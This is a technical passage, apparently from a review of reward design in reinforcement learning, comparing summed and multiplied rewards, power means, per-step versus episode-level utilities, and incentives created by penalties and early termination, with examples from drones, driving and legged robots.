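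The same reasoning applies to the robot if deliveries take the place of years. Suppose the designer values a gamble on deliveries at its average, and doesn't care how much battery a robot has saved if it has delivered nothing. The utility is then $x \times V(y)$, where $V$ is any function of economy. If $V(y) = 0.3 + 0.7y$, for example, Sprint scores 0.37, Steady 0.43 and Idle 0. Staying at the dock earns nothing, but delivering everything with an economy of zero still earns 0.3.

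Multiplying scores also requires them to have a lower limit. Miyamoto and colleagues point out that if a state of health is worse than death, its quality score is negative and more years of it are worse. That is right for medicine, but a robot whose economy score fell below zero would be rewarded for doing its task worse. *Generalized Utility Independence and Some Implications* proves a related result for the additive and multiplicative forms and a third, similar one. If utility has no upper or lower bound, either some preferences reverse or the additive form must hold.

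*The Zero-Condition* also suggests a test for weighted sums, which is whether any term is worthless without another. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training language-model agents, describes a reward that adds scores for correctness and grounding, then subtracts penalties for cost, redundancy and the number of actions. Every term except correctness counts the same whether the answer is right or wrong. If good grounding is worthless without a correct answer, a sum is the wrong form for this reward, whatever the weights.

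### The geometric mean and the effect of rescaling

Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020), in *How to Train your Quadrotor*, believed they were the first to propose multiplication as a deliberate way of designing rewards for better learning. Their objection to adding was that an agent can ignore one objective if it does well enough on another. They wanted a rule that worked like a logical "and", and chose a geometric mean:

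$$r = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} \min(1,\, r_i + \epsilon)\right)^{1/n}.$$

The formula adds a small constant $\epsilon$ to every score, caps the results at 1, multiplies them and takes the $n$th root. Without the root, the reward would shrink as the number of objectives grew. Ten scores of 0.8 have a product of only 0.11, but their geometric mean is 0.8. Without the constant, a single score of zero would make the reward zero, whatever the other scores were.

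Together, the constant and the root weaken the veto. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, an agent with one perfect score and one zero gets 0.1. An agent with nine perfect scores and one zero gets 0.63, which is more than the 0.61 it would get for scoring 0.6 on all ten objectives. With many objectives, neglecting one can therefore still be the best behaviour.

Mysore and colleagues claim that multiplication is insensitive to the scale of the scores but sensitive to shifts. This is true of a plain product. Doubling every economy score left the order of the plans unchanged, but adding a constant can change it. If the designer adds 1 to every economy score, Sprint comes first with 1.1, ahead of Steady with 0.96. If they add 1 to every task score instead, Idle comes first with 1.0, ahead of Steady with 0.96, because its task score is no longer zero.

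The insensitivity to scale is of limited use because designers usually start with a penalty and have to convert it into a score. Mysore and colleagues, for example, divide the drone's tracking error by a maximum of 300 degrees per second and subtract the result from 1. Changing that maximum rescales the penalty but doesn't multiply the score by a constant, so it can change which behaviour earns the most reward.

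The same thing happens to the delivery robot. Sprint uses 90% of the battery and Steady uses 40%. If the designer divides energy use by two full batteries instead of one, the economy scores become 0.55 for Sprint and 0.8 for Steady. The products are then 0.55 and 0.48, so Sprint wins, as it does for any maximum above 1.65 batteries. A designer who multiplies scores doesn't have to choose weights but must choose ranges, which also affect the result.

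Some products bring fixed weights back completely. In *RL + Model-based Control* (2023), a legged robot's reward for imitating a reference movement is a product of four scores, for the height of its body, its velocity, its turning rate and the position of its feet. Each score is an exponential of the squared error, and multiplying exponentials adds their exponents:

$$\prod_i e^{-(e_i/\sigma_i)^2} = e^{-\sum_i (e_i/\sigma_i)^2}.$$

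For any single time step, this product ranks outcomes exactly as a weighted sum of squared errors does, with weights of $1/\sigma_i^2$. The designers therefore set the weights when they chose a $\sigma$ of 0.05 for height and 0.5 for turning rate. No score reaches zero, but an error of twice $\sigma$ reduces the reward by 98%.

### Flying a quadrotor with a multiplied reward

Mysore and colleagues developed their rule for a racing drone with four rotors. A neural network had to turn the pilot's commands into signals for the motors. An earlier system for the same drone, Neuroflight, used a reward that summed five terms of very different sizes. Its controllers did well in simulation, but only one out of dozens could fly the real drone, and that one made the motors overheat.

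The new system, RE+AL, scores how closely the drone follows the commanded rotation, how close each of the four motors stays to the 34% thrust needed for hovering, and how smoothly each motor's signal changes. It takes one geometric mean of the four thrust scores and another of the four smoothness scores, then takes the geometric mean of those two results and the tracking score. This grouping gives the tracking score an exponent of 1/3 and each of the eight motor scores an exponent of 1/12, whereas a single geometric mean of all nine scores would give each 1/9.

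| Real flights | Average tracking error (degrees per second) | Average current (amps) |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned conventional controller | 5.01 | 8.07 |
| Neuroflight (sum) | 5.19 | 22.87 |
| RE+AL (geometric mean) | 4.20 | 5.86 |

Every controller trained with RE+AL could fly the real drone, and training took under 50 minutes instead of nearly nine hours. The drone also drew about three-quarters less current than with Neuroflight. These improvements can't be attributed to multiplying alone, because the researchers also replaced the individual scores, gave the network more information, including its own previous action, and trained it on constantly changing commands instead of long steady ones. An agent that can't observe its previous action will have difficulty keeping its signals smooth under any reward. The comparison also includes only one Neuroflight controller, and the researchers had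 to cut its test flights short because of the heat.

The drone still tended to follow commands to turn left or right well, sometimes at the expense of rolling and pitching accurately. Multiplying scores protects an objective from being neglected only if that objective has its own factor. All three rotations share a single tracking score, so the geometric mean does not require each one to be accurate separately.

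### A cleaner test on four simulated tasks

To isolate the effect of multiplication, Mysore and colleagues trained agents on four standard simulated tasks, using either each task's usual summed reward or a multiplied version. HalfCheetah and Ant are running robots, while Acrobot and Pendulum involve swinging a jointed arm or a pole upright and holding it there. They trained with three common learning algorithms (DDPG, PPO and SAC) and scored every group of agents with both the sum and the product. This table gives the average scores on the summed reward, first for agents trained on the sum and then for those trained on the product.

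| Task | DDPG | PPO | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,273 / 1,659 | 1,875 / 1,435 | 949 / 1,260 |
| Ant | 1,687 / 1,543 | 362 / 198 | 1,300 / −138 |
| Acrobot | 463 / 649 | 462 / 514 | 513 / 736 |
| Pendulum | 298 / 349 | 287 / 312 | 416 / 405 |

Agents trained on the product did better than the others in six of the twelve cases when scored by the measure the others had trained on, and in nine when scored by the product.

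On HalfCheetah, agents trained on the product with DDPG and PPO had lower summed scores, as expected. Agents trained on the sum ran further by using more energy and pushing more of their joints to the limit, and the extra distance outweighed the penalties. On Pendulum, some agents trained on the sum ignored the penalties for speed and turning force, while those trained on the product always met both objectives.

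The researchers emphasise consistency most. In 19 of 24 comparisons, the scores of agents trained on the product varied less between training runs, and in 13 of those the variation fell by more than half. The evidence is weaker than the count suggests, because the 24 comparisons come from only 12 pairs of agent groups, each scored in two ways. Two of the 19 are also SAC on Ant, where the scores of agents trained on the product varied less because those agents consistently failed.

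Acrobot is the fairest comparison, because it was the only task where both versions used the same normalised scores, with no tuned weights. On the other three, the multiplied version also replaced the usual scores with normalised ones, so either change could explain the results. On Acrobot, agents trained on the product had higher averages with all three algorithms and on both measures. The researchers observed that agents trained on the sum got stuck in local optima. But the agents trained on the product varied less between runs in only three of the six comparisons. They varied less in five of the six when variation was measured as a proportion of the average score, which is fairer when the averages differ so much. So the best evidence from these experiments is that multiplying improved performance on one task, with some evidence that it also made results more consistent.

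Mysore and colleagues blame the normalised progress score for SAC's failure on Ant. The agents got stuck early in training, and they also failed when trained on that score alone, which is good evidence that multiplication wasn't needed for the failure. But SAC learned the task well from the usual sum. The geometric mean only works with scores in a limited range, so if normalising a score makes it harder to learn from, that is a drawback of the geometric mean.

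### Averages between the minimum and the sum

Two of the quadrotor researchers later placed the geometric mean within a larger family. El Mabsout, Abdelgawad and Mancuso (2025), in *Closing the intent-to-behavior gap via Fulfillment Priority Logic*, combine scores with a power mean:

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}.$$

With $p = 1$ this is an ordinary average, which ranks plans the same way as an equally weighted sum. It approaches the geometric mean as $p$ approaches 0, and the lowest score as $p$ falls towards minus infinity. The table applies four members of the family to the robot, using the weakened Steady.

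| Rule | Sprint | Weakened Steady | Idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average ($p = 1$) | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Geometric mean ($p = 0$) | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Harmonic mean ($p = -1$) | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Minimum | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0 |

A lower $p$ makes it harder to compensate for a bad score with a good one. El Mabsout and colleagues calculate the lowest score possible for a given average, which occurs when all the other scores are perfect. For two objectives and an ordinary average of 0.5, one score can be 0, as Idle's is. If the geometric mean is 0.5, each score must be at least 0.25, and with $p = -2$ the minimum rises to 0.38. Their paper quotes 0.38 for an average of 0.9, but its formula gives 0.82, and even with an ordinary average the minimum would be 0.8. The choice of $p$ therefore matters most when overall performance is mediocre, as it usually is early in training.

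They set priorities in two ways. The first is to square a score, which doubles its exponent in a geometric mean. They do this in the Pendulum task with the score for keeping the pole upright. The second deliberately uses the sensitivity to shifts by adding an offset $\delta$, which replaces a score $y$ with $(y + \delta)/(1 + \delta)$. This gives the score a floor, so the agent has less to gain from improving it until the other scores are reasonably good. On a simulated moon landing, they use an offset of 0.5 for saving fuel, 0.1 for landing accurately and none for getting near the landing pad. With an offset of 0.5 on the delivery robot's economy score, the original Steady still beats Sprint, by 0.44 to 0.40, but Sprint wins when the offset is above 0.65.

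Their clearest evidence comes from Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. At each step, the usual reward is the robot's speed plus 1, minus a small penalty for effort. Agents trained on that reward often collected about 1,000 points by standing still. With the new rule and the same learning algorithm, agents averaged 2,289 points on the usual reward over ten runs, compared with 750 without the new rule. Standing still scored 0.000038 under the new rule. But the new reward also had no bonus for each step and scored the speed of every limb separately. Removing the bonus from the usual sum, without multiplying anything, might have stopped the agents from standing still. The comparison was made after only 48,000 training steps, and the researchers acknowledge that their method learns quickly but reaches a lower final performance.

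*Sim-Anchored Learning for On-the-Fly Adaptation* (2023) leaves the task reward unchanged and instead multiplies the agent's estimate of its long-run return by three factors that discourage jerky or extreme commands, then takes the fourth root of the product. Each factor has the form $w/(w + L)$, where $L$ measures the unwanted behaviour and $w$ is a threshold. The factor is 1 when $L$ is zero and one half when $L$ equals $w$. It never reaches zero, so rough control can greatly lower the score but can't reduce it to zero.

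### Multiplied rewards for driving

The largest experiments with products are in simulated driving. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) rewards a car at each step for the percentage of its route it completes in that step, multiplied by a factor for each minor fault, such as speeding. The factor is 1 if the car obeys the rule and lower if it doesn't. Serious faults, such as collisions, end the episode. The paper compares this reward with Roach, a popular alternative that adds separate rewards for things such as being in the right position and travelling at the right speed.

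Jaeger and colleagues measured performance with a driving score, the percentage of the route completed, reduced for every infraction. Which reward produced the best score depended on the size of the mini-batch, the number of examples used in each training update.

| Mini-batch size | Summed reward | Multiplied reward |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 34 | 21 |
| 1,024 | 2 | 38 |

With the larger mini-batch, agents trained on the sum got stuck standing still on many routes, because a stationary car still earned good scores for position and direction. Some also learned to wait at green lights until they turned red, since the reward for correct speed was easy to earn while stopped at a red light. Neither behaviour earns any reward when every reward is multiplied by progress. With 300 million steps of experience and a still larger mini-batch, the agent trained on the multiplied reward reached a driving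 score of 64.

The two rewards differ in more than how they combine their terms. Roach's terms come from hand-written rules about where the car should be and how fast it should go. These rules give an agent detailed guidance early in training, but they also contain mistakes. The multiplied reward leaves this guidance out, which may explain why it did worse with the smaller mini-batch. The driving score is also a product, so it favours agents trained on a multiplied reward. Even so, a score of 2 is a failure by any measure, and the agents' behaviour shows they were collecting rewards for standing still.

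Jaeger and colleagues add that if an agent can't avoid a fault early in training, such as giving an uncomfortable ride, the factor for that fault must stay above zero, or the agent will receive no reward. *Beyond Policy Support* (2026) uses six factors with such floors in its driving reward. Five of them, including those for lane position, speed and distance from other traffic, can't fall below 0.1, and the factor for comfort can't fall below 0.5. Bad driving therefore reduces the reward for progress without making it negative, although the full reward also subtracts separate penalties for near misses. Because the floors also multiply, a car that breaks most of the rules at once still earns almost nothing for moving forward. One factor at 0.1 leaves 10% of the reward for progress, two leave 1%, and all six at their lowest leave 0.0005%.

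## Combining at each step, over an episode or over averages

An agent receives scores at every step, so its designer must decide when to combine them as well as how. The designer can combine the scores at each step and add up the results, combine the totals at the end of each episode, or combine the averages over many episodes. A weighted sum favours the same behaviour in all three cases, but a product may favour different behaviour depending on the choice.

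Suppose an episode lasts two steps. An alternating robot scores 1 for the task and 0 for economy on the first step, then 0 and 1 on the second. A balanced robot scores 0.5 for each objective on each step.

| Rule | Alternating | Balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Add everything, in any order | 2 | 2 |
| Multiply at each step, then add | 0 | 0.5 |
| Total each objective, then multiply | 1 | 1 |

With task scores $x_1, x_2$ and economy scores $y_1, y_2$, the product of the totals is

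$$(x_1 + x_2)(y_1 + y_2) = x_1y_1 + x_2y_2 + x_1y_2 + x_2y_1.$$

Multiplying at each step keeps only the first two terms. The last two give credit for a good task score at one step and good economy at another, and all of the alternating robot's reward comes from them. A weighted sum has no terms that combine different steps.

Whether to multiply at each step or over a longer period depends on when the harm or benefit occurs. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car that hits things. The risk of injury rises faster than the force of impact, and many gentle bumps don't add up to one violent crash, so the designer should score each impact separately. With battery use, if only the day's total matters, a robot that works at full speed all morning and rests all afternoon may be just as good as one that works at half speed all day.

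### Averaging before or after multiplying

Episodes can also differ from one another, so the designer has to choose whether to combine the objectives before or after averaging. Let $\mathbf{G}$ be the list of returns from one episode, with one return for each objective, and let $u$ be the utility function that turns the list into a single number. The two criteria are

$$\text{expected scalarised return (ESR)} = \mathbb{E}[u(\mathbf{G})],$$

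$$\text{scalarised expected return (SER)} = u(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{G}]).$$

ESR is the average utility of an episode, and SER is the utility of the average episode. They are equal if the utility function $u$ is a weighted sum.

Treat each of the delivery robot's days as an episode, and let $u$ be the product of task and economy. If the robot tosses a coin each day to choose between Sprint and Idle, its ESR is the average daily product, 0.05, and its SER is the product of the averages, 0.275. The weakened Steady scores 0.20 under both, so it is better than the coin toss under ESR but worse under SER. Under ESR, a coin toss can never beat the better of its two plans, because its average utility lies between theirs. Under SER it can beat both, and the best mixture here uses Sprint on five days out of nine.

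*AETDICE* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three actions, where $u$ is the logarithm of the product of two totals. The product is 9 for the first and third actions and 16 for the second, which would fit totals of 9 and 1, 4 and 4, and 1 and 9. The second action is best under ESR, which applies $u$ to each episode's totals and then averages. Under SER, which averages the totals before applying $u$, the best policy takes the first and third actions half the time each, because their average totals have a product of 25. No weighted sum of the totals makes the second action best.

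The logarithm does not change which policy is best under SER, because it preserves the order of the products. It can matter a great deal under ESR, because any chance of an episode with a total of zero makes the average logarithm minus infinity but may barely change the average product.

ESR suits outcomes that people experience one episode at a time. A patient who will have a treatment once cares about how their own cure and side effects combine, not about the average patient. SER suits a company that processes thousands of videos a day and cares about its average power use, speed and delay. The delivery company might use SER for its electricity bill and ESR for its customers, because a good monthly average may not make up for a day without parcels.

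### A work schedule judged by the day and by the month

Mertens and colleagues illustrate why timing matters with an example of three workers who share three tasks involving a toxic substance. Each worker does one task a day for 30 days, and more skilled workers absorb less of the substance. A worker's score falls steeply as their dose passes 25 in a day or 400 in a month.

If the most skilled worker always does the most toxic task and the least skilled always does the safest, the three daily doses are about 17.5, 10 and 8. All are below 25, so the schedule is good on any single day, but it is bad over the month because the most skilled worker absorbs about 525. An agent that Mertens and colleagues trained on daily scores tended to keep the workers in these tasks.

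An agent trained for ESR rotated the workers so that each had a monthly total near 400. One trained for SER protected the two more skilled workers at the expense of the third. At least part of this difference probably comes from training rather than from the criteria, judging by the paper's utility formula. Monthly utility is the sum of the three workers' scores, each from 0 to 1. Three totals of 400 score 0.5 each, or 1.5 in total. Giving the least skilled worker the most toxic task every day scores about 1.98, because the other two workers score almost 1 each. Sacrificing one worker is therefore better than an even rotation under ESR as well, but the ESR agent didn't learn to do it. The researchers used a different algorithm for each criterion and ran each only three times.

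The sacrifice scores higher than the even rotation because the formula adds the workers' scores. If it multiplied them, the even rotation would score 0.125 and the sacrifice almost zero. Another agent was trained on a product, but the product was of the daily, monthly and long-run utilities, each of which was still a sum over workers. That agent gave the least skilled worker even more of the most toxic work.

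### Why the agent has to remember its earlier rewards

Many algorithms, including the widely used Q-learning, estimate a value for each action in each state. The value is the return the agent can expect if it takes that action and chooses the best actions afterwards. These algorithms rely on the Bellman equation,

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big],$$

where $s'$ is the next state. An action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. The agent can ignore whatever it earned before reaching $s$, because those earlier rewards add the same amount to the total for every available action.

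This no longer works if the designer applies a nonlinear utility to the totals, because the utility of past and future rewards together is not the sum of their separate utilities. Vamplew and Foale (2026), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, describe an agent whose first step earns 4 on one of two objectives, picked with equal probability, and 0 on the other. On the second step it can choose to earn 4 on either objective. If the utility is the lower of the two totals, an agent that remembers its first reward always scores 4, while one that sees only the current state has to guess and averages 2. If the utility is the product of the totals, the scores are 16 and 8.

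The usual remedy is to include the running totals in the state. Kim and colleagues then reward the agent at each step for the increase in utility:

$$\tilde r_t = u(\text{totals so far} + \mathbf{r}_t) - u(\text{totals so far}).$$

When $u$ is a product, the alternating robot earns 0 and then 1, and the balanced robot earns 0.25 and then 0.75. Each robot's rewards add up to 1, the product of its episode totals. An ordinary algorithm can therefore maximise ESR if the agent can observe its running totals.

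This has a practical drawback, because the agent still needs its rewards after training. A robot's designers may have measured those rewards with motion-capture equipment or thermal cameras that are available only in the laboratory. Vamplew and Foale suggest training a model to predict the rewards and using its predictions both during and after the agent's training. In their example, the model would predict the average first reward, which is 2 on each objective. An agent trained with the true rewards but given these predictions afterwards would have to guess again. If the agent also had a second route that always gave 3 on both objectives, training with the predictions would teach it to take that route instead.

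Designers often add small rewards for progress to speed up learning. *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) suggests that when the utility is nonlinear, these rewards may have to become a separate objective so that they don't distort the utility.

### When the best action depends on other episodes

Under SER, an agent may need more than a memory of the current episode. Vamplew and colleagues describe a space trader who needs to succeed at least 88% of the time. The trader's best fixed plan was to take the pirate route out and the safe route back.

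A value-based algorithm finds a different plan because it works backwards from the end. For the return trip, the safe route always succeeds and takes 10 units, and the pirate route succeeds 90% of the time and takes 7.9 on average. The teleporter falls short of the 88% requirement, so the algorithm selects the pirate route, the quicker of the other two. After that choice, only the safe route out keeps the success rate for the whole journey above 88%. The resulting plan succeeds 90% of the time and takes 19.9 units, while the best fixed plan is equally safe and takes 14.5.

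The 88% requirement allows the pirate route on only one leg. Using it on the way out saves 7.5 units compared with the safest plan, while using it on the way back saves only 2.1. At the far planet, though, the algorithm can't determine how much of the permitted risk the trader has already taken. That depends on how many other trips failed on the way out, and the running totals for the current trip don't include those trips. Applying the requirement to each trip separately doesn't help either. A single trip either succeeds or fails, so the trader would have to take the safe route both ways, which takes 22 units.

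Ding and colleagues tested the basic algorithm and three modifications on this problem, training each version 20 times. The modifications were redesigned rewards, statistics gathered across episodes, and committing to a complete route at the start. None was a general solution, and noisy value estimates seriously disrupted learning. The teleporter's 85% success rate is three percentage points below the requirement, so a small overestimate of that rate can make the teleporter look acceptable and change the agent's whole plan.

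Methods that adjust the whole policy at once avoid this problem. For a product of averages, there is also a convenient reformulation. The policy that maximises $\mathbb{E}[x]\,\mathbb{E}[y]$ also maximises

$$\log \mathbb{E}[x] + \log \mathbb{E}[y].$$

Each average is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each state, so the objective is a concave function of those frequencies. An optimiser that works with the frequencies directly therefore can't get stuck at a local optimum. Kim and colleagues use this approach to learn from a fixed set of recorded episodes. They can also handle nonlinear utilities within each episode by adding running totals to the state.

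### What a single reward can express

Multiplying at each step avoids all these difficulties. The product is an ordinary reward that depends only on the current state and action, so the Bellman equation holds and the agent doesn't need to remember its totals. But the agent then maximises a different quantity, on which the alternating robot scores zero.

A better-designed step reward can't solve this in general. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) studied rules that rank policies by their average returns on several objectives. They prove that a scalar Markov reward, a single number that depends only on the current state and action, can reproduce such a ranking only if a weighted sum of the objectives' rewards can. Except in degenerate cases, a scalar Markov reward therefore can't express maximising the worst-performing objective, giving one objective strict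 priority, or maximising one objective subject to a minimum on another.

No scalar reward can reproduce the ranking given by a product of averages either, as the delivery robot example shows. The product is 0.1 for Sprint, 0 for Idle and 0.275 for an even coin toss between them, so the coin toss ranks above both plans. Under any scalar reward, the coin toss's average return is halfway between those of Sprint and Idle, so it cannot exceed both.

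Skalse and Abate also prove that if the discount factor is at least 0.5 and two scalar rewards rank all conceivable individual histories in the same order, the return from one must be a positive multiple of the return from the other, plus a constant. So a designer can't, for example, write a step reward whose return is always the logarithm of the original return. This matters for a designer who prefers a guaranteed return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, because utility functions such as the logarithm are the standard way to express that caution. The restriction doesn't apply when each state reveals everything that led to it, and adding running totals to the state avoids the restriction for a similar reason.

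Bowling and colleagues give five conditions for a step reward to exist, and multiplying averages violates a different one from multiplying episode totals. A product of averages violates the condition on mixing. Sprint beats Idle, but if the designer mixes an even chance of Sprint into both options, the choice becomes Sprint or a coin toss between Sprint and Idle, and the coin toss wins. A product of episode totals violates the condition on time. Histories with totals of (1, 0) and (0, 1) both have a product of zero. If both begin with an extra step that scores (1, 0), their totals become (2, 0) and (1, 1), and their products become 0 and 1. The condition allows the extra step only to scale the preference between the histories, but no factor can turn a difference of zero into a difference of one.

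These results concern the ranking of all policies. A weaker standard requires only that the reward make the right policy the best one. Some scalar reward does this for any policy that always takes the same action in the same state, so a designer who already knew the right behaviour could write a reward for it. Skalse and Abate use the stricter standard because training rarely finds the best policy in a complex task, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect policies correctly. Even the weaker standard is hard to meet when the best policy is a coin toss, because any scalar reward that makes the coin toss optimal makes Sprint and Idle optimal too.

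### Nonlinear rules inside PPO

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a common algorithm that adjusts the policy directly. It makes actions with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. It also limits each update by clipping, which typically means that once an action has become 20% more likely, the algorithm gives no further credit for raising its probability.

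With a weighted sum, the designer's fixed weights simply multiply the advantages, as Terekhov and Gulcehre (2024) show in *In Search for Architectures and Loss Functions in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. With a product of two average returns $J_1$ and $J_2$, the direction of improvement is

$$\nabla(J_1 J_2) = J_2 \nabla J_1 + J_1 \nabla J_2.$$

The weight on each objective is now the average return on the other. The algorithm has to estimate these weights, and they change as the agent learns.

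In an appendix, Ambadkar and colleagues report trying four nonlinear methods inside PPO, all of which failed:

- They weighted each objective by the inverse of its margin above a worst-case value, which corresponds to maximising the logarithm of a product. Small errors caused large swings in the weights. If the true margin is 0.04 and the estimate is 0.02, for example, the weight doubles. Limiting the weights reduced the swings but lost the benefits of the product.
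- They replaced the weighted sum of losses with a smooth maximum, to concentrate on the objective that was doing worst. Strong settings made training unstable, and weak ones behaved like a weighted sum.
- They added a bonus to the advantages based on the distance to a target outcome. The bonus was the same for every action in a given state, so it couldn't help the agent choose between them.
- They used a nonlinear rule only when clipping was inactive, which caused abrupt changes in the weights.

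They attribute all four failures to clipping. The clipping limit works for advantages with fixed weights, but when the weights vary with the data, it allows some updates to be too large and makes others too small. This explanation is plausible, but the appendix gives no figures for the failed methods.

The failures are also weak evidence about multiplying at each step, because all four methods changed the losses, advantages or weights inside the algorithm, whereas PPO receives a step product as an ordinary reward. Mysore and colleagues' PPO agents learned from step products, with mixed results compared with sums. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GraphAllocBench*, use PPO with a smooth version of the Chebyshev rule to reach dents in the Pareto front of resource-allocation problems. Mertens and colleagues' SER agent used a variant of PPO that applied the utility to estimated average returns.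 It learned a schedule for the three workers that was closer to the high-scoring sacrifice than the ESR agent's rotation was. PPO can therefore learn from some nonlinear rules, and the failures may have more to do with how those four methods changed its updates.

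## Negative rewards and episodes that can end early

A fall, a crash or a finished delivery usually ends an episode, and the reward after that is zero. An agent that expects negative total reward from continuing therefore does better to end the episode, and one that expects positive total reward may delay finishing. So the agent's behaviour can depend on whether the designer writes energy use as a negative penalty or a positive score, even in a weighted sum.

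### When every step costs something

Suppose each step costs $c$, and falling costs $K$ once and ends the episode. An agent that falls immediately has a return of $-K$. One that carries on forever without succeeding has a return of $-c/(1-\gamma)$. Falling is better when

$$\frac{c}{1-\gamma} > K, \qquad \text{or} \qquad c > (1-\gamma)K.$$

With a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty of 10 for falling deters this agent only if the penalty per step is less than 0.1. The problem is worst early in training, because the agent cannot yet do the task well enough to earn the reward for finishing it.

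*Load-Aware Quadruped Navigation with Online Contact-based Geometry Estimation* (2026) gives the weights for a four-legged robot that has to reach a goal. Success earns 400 and each step costs 0.5. The episode also ends if the robot's body touches something, which costs 10, if time runs out, which costs 40, or if the robot gets stuck, which costs 50. The cheapest way to fail is therefore to bump into something straight away. Suppose an attempt takes 100 steps whether it succeeds or times out, and ignore discounting. If the robot succeeds with probability $p$, trying is better than an immediate bump when

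$$400p - 40(1-p) - 50 > -10, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > 0.18.$$

The full reward also has terms for the robot's velocity and heading, which can make trying worthwhile at a lower chance of success.

Penalties for clumsy movement can have the same effect as a penalty for time. Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained four-legged robots on a weighted sum of nine terms. A robot receives 1.5 per second for perfectly following the commanded speed and turning rate, and the penalty for vertical movement is four times the square of the vertical speed. Leaving aside a bonus for long steps, the penalty for bouncing at more than 0.61 metres per second is larger than the reward for perfect tracking. None of the nine terms penalises a fall, so under the plain sum a robot that can't yet move smoothly may do better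 by falling and ending the episode.

Episodes can also end because of a time limit. Rudin and colleagues stop each episode after at most 20 seconds, but the robot can't observe the time. If the algorithm treated a time-out like a fall, a robot that was walking well would appear to lose all its later rewards for no reason. They therefore add an estimate of the rewards the robot would have earned after each time-out. This raised the total reward by about 10 to 20% on both flat and rough ground.

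### When every step pays

Now suppose each step earns $b$, and completing the task earns $B$ and ends the episode. Waiting one more step before finishing is worthwhile when

$$b + \gamma B > B, \qquad \text{or} \qquad b > (1-\gamma)B.$$

If waiting is worthwhile now, it will be just as worthwhile at the next step, so the agent never finishes. With a discount factor of 0.99, a delivery robot that earns 0.9 per step for being near the customer's door will wait there forever unless the delivery earns at least 90.

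Adding a constant to every step can turn one problem into the other. For the agent on a grid, a four-move route to the goal had a return of 7 and a ten-move route a return of 1. If the designer adds 2 to every step, the returns become 15 and 21, and the slower route is better. In general, an episode of $n$ steps gains

$$k + \gamma k + \dots + \gamma^{n-1}k = k\,\frac{1-\gamma^n}{1-\gamma}$$

from a constant $k$. This is the same for every policy only if all episodes last equally long.

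The same thing happens when a designer restates a penalty as a positive score. Adding half the economy score gives the delivery robot 0.5 more per step than subtracting half its energy use. That made no difference when the robot was comparing three fixed plans, but if its episodes end on delivery, it earns an extra 0.5 for every step it delays.

Robots that learn to walk often receive a bonus for staying upright. In *Variable-Impedance Muscle Coordination under Slow-Rate Control Frequencies and Limited Observation Conditions* (2025), a simulated one-legged robot earns 1 for every step without a fall, plus its forward speed up to a target. Hopping at 1 metre per second would earn twice as much per step as standing still. But with a discount factor of 0.99, and ignoring the other reward terms, a robot that falls more than about once in 100 steps when hopping, as a beginner might, would get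 a higher return by standing still.

The usual formula for following a commanded speed also rewards robots that don't move. Rudin and colleagues use $e^{-\text{error}^2/0.25}$, so a robot that stands still when told to walk at 0.3 metres per second gets 70% of the full reward for speed. *Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026) also uses an exponential formula, and describes robots that stop in front of stepping stones and balance beams to avoid falling. A common remedy is to reward the robot for reaching a position, but the robot in this paper doesn't track its position. The designers instead added a bonus for keeping its forward speed within a band around the command.

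Designers can also reward or penalise the ending itself. The algorithms SEAC and MOSEAC, for example, have separate rewards for crashing and for reaching the goal. *Explosive Jumping with Rigid and Articulated Soft Quadrupeds* (2025) gives a jumping robot +0.1 for reaching the last step of an episode and −0.1 for ending it early, and rewards an accurate landing only if the robot reaches that step. A larger penalty for falling discourages a robot from falling on purpose, but it also gives a robot in front of a balance beam more reason to stop.

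### Negative numbers in a product

Multiplication causes a separate problem when the task reward can be negative. Suppose the designer multiplies that reward by an economy factor from 0 to 1.

| Task reward | Wasteful robot (factor 0.1) | Economical robot (factor 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 |
| −10 | −1 | −10 |

The economical robot earns more when the task goes well, as intended, but the wasteful robot earns more when it goes badly, because the small factor shrinks its loss. The slope of a product $xy$ with respect to $y$ is $x$, so a negative task reward reverses the incentive to save energy. If both numbers can be negative, a robot that fails at both objectives earns a positive reward. For example, a task reward of −10 times an economy score of −0.5 is +5.

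One way to avoid this is to keep every number in the product positive. *SCOPE-RL* (2026), which trains language models to reason, multiplies a positive score for useful steps by penalty factors that are above 0 and at most 1. This is harder in robotics, where the reward to be multiplied often already contains penalties.

Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026) encountered this in *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, which trains a simulated four-legged robot with an arm in lunar gravity. Their training method multiplies the reward by $1-\delta$, where $\delta$ grows from 0 towards 1 as the robot breaks its safety limits. The factor also applies to all later rewards in the episode. Suppose the robot draws too much power and has a total reward of −2. With $\delta = 0.5$ its reward becomes −1, and with $\delta = 1$ that reward and all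 later ones become 0. The penalty for power use therefore shrinks or disappears when the robot exceeds its power limit.

They solved this by rewriting the terms for power, smoothness and stability as rewards that can't fall below zero, so a violation always reduces the reward. The robot trained with limits spent up to ten times less time outside its soft limits than one trained without them, and never broke a hard limit. That comparison tests the limits, not the rewritten terms, so the argument for rewriting them depends on the arithmetic. The change also rewards doing nothing again, because a robot standing calmly out of reach of its target still earns the rewards for low power and smooth movement.

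### Clipping the total at zero

Rudin and colleagues released their training code as legged_gym, which has an option called "only positive rewards". LeggedGym-Ex's *Developing Custom Reward Functions*, a guide to a maintained version of the code, shows how it works. The program multiplies each term by its weight, adds the results and replaces any negative total with zero:

$$r = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_i w_i r_i\Big).$$

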